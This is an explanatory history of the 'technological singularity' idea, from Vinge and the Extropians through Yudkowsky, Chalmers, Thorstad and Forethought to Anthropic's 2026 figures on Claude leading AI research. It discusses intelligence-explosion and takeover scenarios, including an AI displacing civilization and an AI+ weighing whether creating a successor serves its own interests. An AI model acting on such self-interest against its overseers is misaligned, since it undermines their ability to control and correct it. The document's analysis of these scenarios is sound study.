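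Alexander Chislenko, a member of the email list, passed on a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine the concept critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list.

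Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in Vinge's work: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He asked whether it would still count as a singularity if the first two turned out to be true and the third false. He also thought the third claim did harm, because if nobody can know anything about the aftermath, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well.

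Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the complaint in his reply and didn't see the problem. Hanson had asked only about Vinge's concept, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered in another message that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity", and that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. But people can look for facts about a future event only once they agree which event they mean.

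Vinge himself claimed only that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is milder than the "completely unknowable" future he had described to Wired.

### An institute, a conference and a business course

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In "The Singularitarian Principles", his essay from that year, he used Mark Plus's word "Singularitarian" for people who work towards the singularity instead of just believing in it. At first he wanted to create superintelligence quickly because he expected it to be benevolent. Within eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence leads to good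 intentions, and he turned to "friendly AI", the problem of building a machine whose goals are safe for people.

From then on, the Institute's message was largely a warning. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes an AI that builds its own robots and displaces human civilization without hostility, by using up the carbon, oxygen and space that people need. The newsletter dates this warning to the Institute's founding and leaves out Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm.

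In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference first held at Stanford and then every year until 2012, mostly in San Francisco and New York. The encyclopedia article *Singularity Summit* lists speakers as different as Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the professional sceptic Michael Shermer. The Institute put attendance at about 1,000 in a talk notice circulated at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. People who came for Kurzweil's curves could also hear about the danger of self-improving machines, and could easily take the two ideas for parts of one theory.

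Kurzweil also helped found Singularity University in September 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the chairman of the X Prize Foundation. NASA (2009) announced on 3 February 2009 that the university would rent space at its Ames Research Center in California. The university offered only short courses, which lasted nine weeks for graduate students, ten days for managers and three days for chief executives. They covered ten fields, from nanotechnology to finance. Google and Nokia were among its early corporate sponsors, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*.

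In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood explains that the university used "singularity" to mean roughly the disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. In this sense, there have been many singularities and there will be many more. The choice makes commercial sense, since a chief executive can prepare for this kind of disruption in a three-day course but can do little about superintelligence. This usage annoyed people who had learned the older meanings. In *Singularity Defined and Refined* (2013), the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia reported often meeting people who thought the singularity had already happened, and blamed the university for describing it as just "dramatic technological change", a definition broad enough to include the iPhone.

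### Yudkowsky's three schools

On 30 September 2007, on the Institute's blog, Yudkowsky published an essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. The recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
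| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be far stranger than most science fiction. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology. Once technology can improve intelligence, each makes the other better. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. | Good and Yudkowsky |

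The strong claim about an intelligence explosion compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each event triggers more than one other on average. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.95 others, a single improvement leads to a total of 20, counting itself, before the process dies out. If the average is 1.05, there are about 130 improvements in the hundredth round alone, and the number keeps rising.

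Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, suppose that machines smarter than people arrive in 2040, and that a forecaster today uses a two-year doubling time to predict how powerful computers will be in 2099.

If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster can't know what will happen to computers after 2040, because minds that nobody can predict will decide it. They might find a completely different way to compute, or stop building computers altogether.

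If the strong explosion claim is true, the forecast is too slow. The curve allows for about 30 doublings between 2040 and 2099, one every two years. Researchers who think a thousand times faster than people would do two years of thinking in 17.5 hours, so if only thinking took time, they would finish all 30 doublings in about three weeks. Factories and experiments would add delays, but there is no reason those delays would make each doubling take exactly two years.

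The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also conflict. The claim that intelligence will grow rapidly until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do, and nobody can justify such a prediction if the future after 2040 is absolutely unpredictable.

All these conflicts concern the period after smarter minds arrive. Someone could consistently use a smooth curve to predict when the first one will arrive and then expect an explosion, as long as they stop using the curve at that point. But Kurzweil extends the same curve from 2029, when he expects human-level machines, to 2045.

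The core claims fit together easily. In one story that combines them, change has been speeding up for thousands of years, and people eventually develop a device that makes its users smarter. Those users design a better device, and before long the world is stranger than most novelists imagined. The story works whether this feedback is weak or strong, and it doesn't require anyone to know the date in advance or the outcome to be entirely unpredictable.

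The essay's categories fit ideas better than people. Yudkowsky lists Vinge only under the second school, although Vinge argued in 1993 that superhuman minds would create still smarter ones in less time, which is the core of the third. Yudkowsky also belongs to one of the schools, so the essay is not a neutral survey. A year after the essay, he published his argument that you can foresee a stronger chess player's victory without foreseeing the moves, which undermines the strong claim about the event horizon.

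Yudkowsky did not count the Extropians' peak of progress as a fourth school. He thought a school needs an argument with premises and conclusions, and he asked what made the peak interesting apart from its definition. His objection is a little unfair, because the Extropians did argue that a peak must exist. But they didn't say what would follow from it, and it's hard to see what anyone living through the peak should do differently.

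He dreaded a "fourth meaning," which he called apocalyptism. He meant the impression people get from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen and that the whole idea is a kind of religion.

### Nine meanings or three features

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

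| Meaning | Proponents |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth in technology, with matching economic and social change | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route | Singularity Institute |
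| Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organization, such as a global "superorganism" | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger gains but more instability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
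| Infinite progress in finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg thought most of these belonged to three main groups, the same three Yudkowsky had described, and he credited Bostrom with noticing them in 1998.

The three schools leave out the complexity disaster. Sandberg's example is a 2007 model of cities by West and others, which includes no intelligent machines. In the model, doubling a city's population more than doubles its wealth and inventions, so the city grows faster than exponentially until it runs short of some resource. It then collapses unless an innovation relaxes the limit. After each innovation the city grows faster and reaches the next limit sooner, so people have to innovate ever faster to avoid collapse.

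What counts as evidence also depends on which meaning is intended. Historical records of population, patents or computing speed can support or weaken the case for accelerating change. Sandberg doubts that such records can settle anything about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because both would begin only when smarter minds exist. The accuracy of Kurzweil's curves therefore would not affect the strength of Good's argument, although the first smarter-than-human machine might come later if the curves flattened.

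Even for accelerating change, the data can be very thin. Sandberg cites an equation that the astronomer Gerald Hawkins based on five data points. It gives the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thought, and puts them in 1926, 2021 and 2045. Each gap is a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many mindsteps would have happened by 2053.

Sandberg also found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion would happen, although he thought this might be the most important problem in the field.

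The computer scientist Amnon Eden went in the opposite direction and looked for what the accounts share. He and three co-authors had earlier described the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*), which would also fit the invention of farming. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, is stricter. He argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century have three features:

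- Acceleration means that the growth rate of some quantity, such as intelligence or computing power per dollar, goes up.
- Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which Eden explains by comparison with an event horizon.
- Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores become meaningless for them.

The features resemble Yudkowsky's schools, but Eden treats them as parts of one idea rather than as rival theories. He can combine them because his versions are close to the schools' core claims. No future could have both acceleration and discontinuity if acceleration meant a smooth curve that people can follow for a century and discontinuity meant that they can't see past the middle of it.

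Eden's definition excludes Singularity University's meaning, since digital photography involves no superintelligence. It also excludes the theory of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that its arrival would matter more than earlier jumps in complexity, such as the origin of life.

A simple model of Sandberg's causes more trouble for Eden's definition. Suppose machine ability rises by one point a year from zero, and nearly all people score between 95 and 105. The machines seem stupid for 95 years, then pass the whole human range in ten and keep improving. People would experience this as a sudden break in history, and it would lead to superintelligence, even though the rate of improvement never changed. Eden could reply that no careful writer expects exactly this, but a definition that depends on who counts as careful can't settle much.

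Eden also found that people use "the singularity" for two nearly opposite prospects. One is that machines become superintelligent and may destroy us, and the other is that humans become superintelligent and overcome disease and ageing. When a newspaper article quotes both a Kurzweil enthusiast and a Singularity Institute researcher, they are talking about different events, but readers can easily think they disagree about whether the same event will be pleasant.

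### The retreat from the word

By 2012 the Institute's own researchers had started to avoid "singularity". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) chose "intelligence explosion" instead, because people associated the older word with claims they would not defend. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or that faster computers necessarily think faster. Using "intelligence explosion" let them defend Good's idea of machines designing better machines without also defending Kurzweil's exponential trends.

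In November 2012 the business school Singularity University acquired Singularity Hub, a technology news site (Singularity University, 2012). On 6 December it announced that it had also bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the address singularity.org. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, said in the announcement that the meaning of the word "singularity" had broadened since 2000. He told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had gone well enough for the Institute to turn to research. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on friendly AI.

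On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit, to avoid confusion with the university. That agreement explains the timing, so the change was not purely a judgment on the old word. But the Institute also wanted to hire mathematicians and computer scientists, and researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A commenter on LessWrong, in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, welcomed the change because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

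AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, later wrote that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that alignment researchers no longer use it much. Heads of AI companies have since revived the word. Alignment researchers instead use a separate term for each part of the old idea: "intelligence explosion" for a cause, "takeoff" for the transition to superintelligence, which can be "hard" (sudden) or "soft" (gradual), and "superintelligence" for the result.

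Separate terms let people express combinations of views that the word "singularity" does not distinguish. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, in which growth is continuous and eventually becomes hyperbolic. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers could produce jumps in ability large enough for a hard takeoff, possibly before machines begin improving themselves.

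## Testing the intelligence explosion argument, 2010 to 2026

Muehlhauser and Salamon kept the term "intelligence explosion", which refers to Good's chain of machines designing better machines. Good hadn't shown that each machine would improve enough on the last to keep the chain going. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to work out exactly what Good had assumed.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

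1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Every step is conditional on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

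Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

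The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI companies have mostly taken this route.

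The third premise is Good's chain. Suppose the people who build the first AI+ are generation 0, and the machine they build, generation 1, is 10% more intelligent than they are. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Generation 1 is therefore at least 10% better than generation 0 at designing intelligent systems, so it can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The same step applies to every later generation, and after 49 generations intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

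If the thesis is false, the chain can stall. Good's chain does so when each improvement is half the size of the one before. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks a 10% gain would more likely lead to breakthroughs that produce a further gain of more than 10%. His evidence is that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design "nothing of importance".

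Chalmers shows that the argument works with any ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, such as programming, so it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. An explosion in programming ability matters to us only if that ability correlates with something we care about, such as the ability to do science.

Even if the machines could keep improving, they or we might choose not to continue. Chalmers thought this was the most likely reason the process would stop. For example, an AI+ might realize that creating a successor is not in its interests. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the United States might block such research, they agreed that it wouldn't, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

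In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 papers about his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had identified as the most promising place to attack.

### Who would notice an explosion

Marcus Hutter agreed with nearly everything Chalmers had written, but he asked how an intelligence explosion would look from inside and from outside. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, perhaps copies of human minds. If its computers become twice as fast and the whole virtual world speeds up evenly, the inhabitants' thoughts, clocks and colleagues all run twice as fast, so they notice no change unless they look out at the physical world, which seems to have slowed down. If the computers speed up hyperbolically, the inhabitants' endless future fits into a finite time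 outside, but nobody inside experiences an explosion.

People outside would see the inhabitants speed up, and for a while they could record events and replay them slowly. But if the virtual world ran a thousand times faster than ours, one day's recording would take almost three years to watch. Hutter also expects the inhabitants to compress their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data can't be told apart from random noise. He doubts that outsiders would connect what they saw with intelligence at all. An explosion could therefore happen without anyone inside or outside recognizing it.

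A world that speeds up evenly is a special case and, as Hutter points out, isn't really an explosion of *intelligence*. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, but they get less new information per hour of thought. Outsiders can also see results without following the reasoning behind them. In Hutter's scenario, the inhabitants send out blueprints for better computers, and outsiders could presumably still measure how fast those computers were.

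Hutter doubts that intelligence can grow without limit on every reasonable scale. Noughts and crosses can be played perfectly, so in a world that contained only that game, even infinitely fast players would produce no intelligence explosion. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure runs from zero to one, so intelligence can't grow to infinity on it. But if people are near the bottom of that scale, machines could still become far more intelligent than us. Hutter suspects there is a lot of room above us, though he admits he can't rule out the opposite.

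### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, takes up the thesis that the commentators had neglected. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours.

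He thinks Chalmers's evidence is far too weak to support the proportionality thesis. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example can't show that gains will stay proportionate through a long chain of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't clearly connect intelligence with design ability. It's also odd to call the difference in design ability small when Turing's achievements are the best evidence that it was large. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support, but they don't show that it is false.

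Thorstad begins his positive case with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He uses growth rates to show how extraordinary the claim of an intelligence explosion is. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a 2014 model by Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The burden is lighter for Chalmers, who allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++.

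The next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. But machines that improve machines also add to the number of researchers, and progress can speed up if that number grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the intelligence explosion argument already include falling research productivity in their models.

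He also expects bottlenecks like those Amdahl's law describes. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and one slow step can delay the rest. Kelly made much the same argument about experiments. Defenders can reply that research at ten times the present pace would still transform the world, but they then give up the claim that the process keeps *accelerating*, unless the machines find ways around the slow steps too.

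Physical limits would also constrain any intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. As with Ord's hyperbola, the strength of this objection depends on how far away the limits are.

His last objection is that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. Researchers have applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, and in each case performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

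Part of this depends on the scale, as with Ord's example of chess ratings. Chalmers had noticed that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it nearly always fails for some other measure, such as the logarithm of the first. But Thorstad is right to ask what defenders mean by a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. One way to avoid the question is to measure how much research the machines do instead of how intelligent they are.

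### More or less than one doubling

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from better software.

In Eth and Davidson's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight, as in the version of Yudkowsky's series with the same increase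 in difficulty, but here the unit is months.

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if each needs more than twice as much. Ideas can become harder to find in either case, so Thorstad's pond argument alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

Eth and Davidson count software as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, either because they run twice as many AI researchers or because of an equally valuable gain in ability. They use r for the number of times software doubles in this sense when the total research ever done on it doubles. If software doubled six times while total research doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

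The threshold follows from two equations. S is the quality of the software, R is the total research done so far, and c is a constant:

S = R^r

dR/dt = cS

The second equation holds because the AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Combining the two gives:

dS/dt = rcS^(2 − 1/r)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p again, with p = 2 − 1/r. When r is above 1, p is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

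*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by the research organization Forethought, cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the equations to several values of r, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| r | p | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Software becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
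| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 | 64 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 3.3 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 9.2 months |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 2.5 months |

The estimated range covers almost every possible outcome. At the low end, the fifth doubling takes more than five years, while at the high end the whole process reaches physical limits within a few months. The central estimate is also close to the threshold. If it is a fifth too high, the true value is 0.96, which is too low for an explosion.

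A fizzle can still start fast. With r at 0.7, AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think may be roughly comparable to the current pace of improvement from software, hardware and spending combined. In the first few months, it might be hard to tell a fizzle from an explosion.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns how good a successor each machine can design, not how long the design takes, so it doesn't settle the matter. With r at 0.7, each generation could still be twice as good as the last but take longer to design. Superintelligence might still arrive eventually.

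Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. One measure of software is the computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Between 2012 and 2017, for instance, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition programs fell eighteen-fold. Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

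Those researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments, whereas the AIs in this scenario have a fixed number of chips. If progress depends more on experiments than on thinking, past progress would lead us to overestimate what the AIs could achieve. Eth and Davidson treat the fixed number of chips as a major obstacle, along with the months it takes to train each new system. They reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the same chips can do more of both. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but it is weaker if they must test each method at full size, because they may use the computing power they save to train larger systems.

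### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI systems could improve chips as well as software. Forethought describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and produces better training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and designs more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

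| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new system | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to change factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold |

"Effective compute" combines computing power with software efficiency. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and it gives the room for software improvement as about 10^12 in one place and 10^13 in another. It expects AI to take over the software work first and the factory work last. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90% if all three loops do. These odds apply only once AI does all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and war.

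The chip loops do better than software largely because of their past returns. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Thorstad's figures for semiconductors give a similar ratio. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while chips kept improving at a steady pace, research effort must have grown eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times per doubling of effort. That is well above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, although Thorstad presents the same history as a warning about diminishing returns.

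Funding for this research also paid for laboratories and equipment, and AI could replace the thinking without replacing those. Forethought therefore expects the return on thinking alone to be lower than five, though probably still above one.

The reasoning is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so each doubling leads to another as long as materials last. If the robots also improve their own design, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

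The estimates of physical limits answer Thorstad's point about transistors, but they are very uncertain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts needs about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Matching human learning efficiency would account for five of the twelve factors of ten in software, and the other seven would come from learning more efficiently than the brain. If past trends hold, software alone could produce about four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI.

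An explosion could therefore happen in stages. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software very quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly, and chips and factories drive later growth. In another, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace because factories take so long to build, and becomes extremely fast only later.

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

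By 2026 AI companies were using their own systems heavily in research, so outsiders could look for signs of these loops. Three claims are easy to confuse: that AI does part of the work of AI research, that this speeds up the research, and that the gain compounds, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner.

There is good evidence that AI does part of the work of developing AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

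The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL4, Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" the work. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

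That is a very large change in six months, but Anthropic calculated the figures itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. "Leads" also suggests more independence than the definition requires. A person still gives the instruction and supervises the work, and leading a well-defined project does not include choosing which projects to pursue.

The index also doesn't measure speed. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people may give Claude work that they would otherwise have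 skipped.

Anthropic estimated the speedup more directly in its August 2026 Risk Report, judging that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The gain is smaller than the share of code AI writes might suggest, partly because people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck, which Anthropic described as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

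Judging the speed-up is hard, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI. Anthropic relied partly on surveys of its staff. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It recommended changing the wording of the surveys, using a larger sample and offering more detailed answer options. It also recommended using other evidence that might reveal a change sooner, and warned that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

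The hardest thing to establish is whether the gain compounds. The threshold of r = 1 applies when AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort. When people still do much of the work, doubling its quality adds less. If it makes research only 26% faster, which is a third of a doubling, r must be above 3 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. In general, r times the fraction of a doubling must be greater than 1.

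A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic was still below this threshold in August. Eth and Davidson guess that AI software, counting new abilities as well as efficiency, doubles about four times a year. Anthropic's pace had less than doubled, so even if the whole speed-up came within a single year, each doubling of software added less than a quarter of a doubling of pace. The loop would then need an r above 4, which is higher than Davidson and Houlden's range.

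But this is an average, and the latest improvements may have added much more than the earlier ones. If AI takes over more of the remaining work, each doubling of software will add more to the pace of research, and the r needed for a self-sustaining loop will fall towards 1. The rise from under 1% to 26% is consistent with a loop that is getting stronger. To confirm that, someone would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effects of more chips, staff and money, which can all speed up research without any feedback.

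The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, or AI could take over the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, where a firm of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. It considers a stall unlikely because progress curves show no sign of flattening, but this is also true of the early part of an S-curve.

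## Economists' definitions of a growth singularity, 1993 to 2026

Economic growth is easier to measure than how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, which the company had to estimate by surveying its staff. Statistical offices add up the market value of what a country produces in a year, correct for price changes and publish the growth rate, so an economist can define a singularity with a number. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize, puts it at the point where growth passes 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in just under four years, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty.

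### People, ideas and more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why growth might have sped up for most of history. Inventing the plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and all of them can use every idea. Michael Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until incomes are back at subsistence level:

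1. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology feeds more people, so population grows in step with technology.
3. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself.

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, close to the exponent von Foerster and his co-authors had found by fitting a curve.

In Kremer's data, about 125,000 people were alive in 1,000,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0003% a year. By 1960 there were three billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. Population had increased about 24,000-fold and its growth rate nearly 7,000-fold. These increases aren't exactly proportional, but under constant exponential growth the rate wouldn't have changed. Kremer also compared societies that were isolated from one another and found that technology and population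 had grown faster in those that started with more people. The comparison works only for isolated societies because others can borrow ideas. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from everywhere.

Rapid technological improvement eventually weakens the loop. Population can't adjust instantly, so incomes rise above subsistence when technology improves quickly. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Population growth then slows even though technology is still improving, and this slowdown has been under way since the 1960s.

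Kremer also discusses a more cautious equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology has to keep getting more researchers to go on improving at the same percentage rate:

dA/dt = gpA^φ

A is technology, p is population and g is each person's research productivity. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at n/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, population growth of 1% a year gives technological growth of 2% a year. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero. Alexander's idea that AI could revive the loop means counting machines in p.

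### Hanson's three modes

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up continuously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as long periods of steady exponential growth with two big jumps between them. He used estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates.

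In 2008 Hanson gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |

Hanson called both jumps singularities. If a third were like them, he wrote, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 and the economy would double every "week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. Hanson's shorter range fits better with the version of the model he preferred in the earlier paper. In that version, the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy hasn't reached yet because the transition from farming is so gradual.

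Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most mental work as well as people, even if they were no smarter. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages, so a cheap substitute for labour would affect nearly everything, whereas a much better way of manufacturing goods would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. Factories could also make machine workers as fast as customers wanted them, while human workers take two decades to raise and educate.

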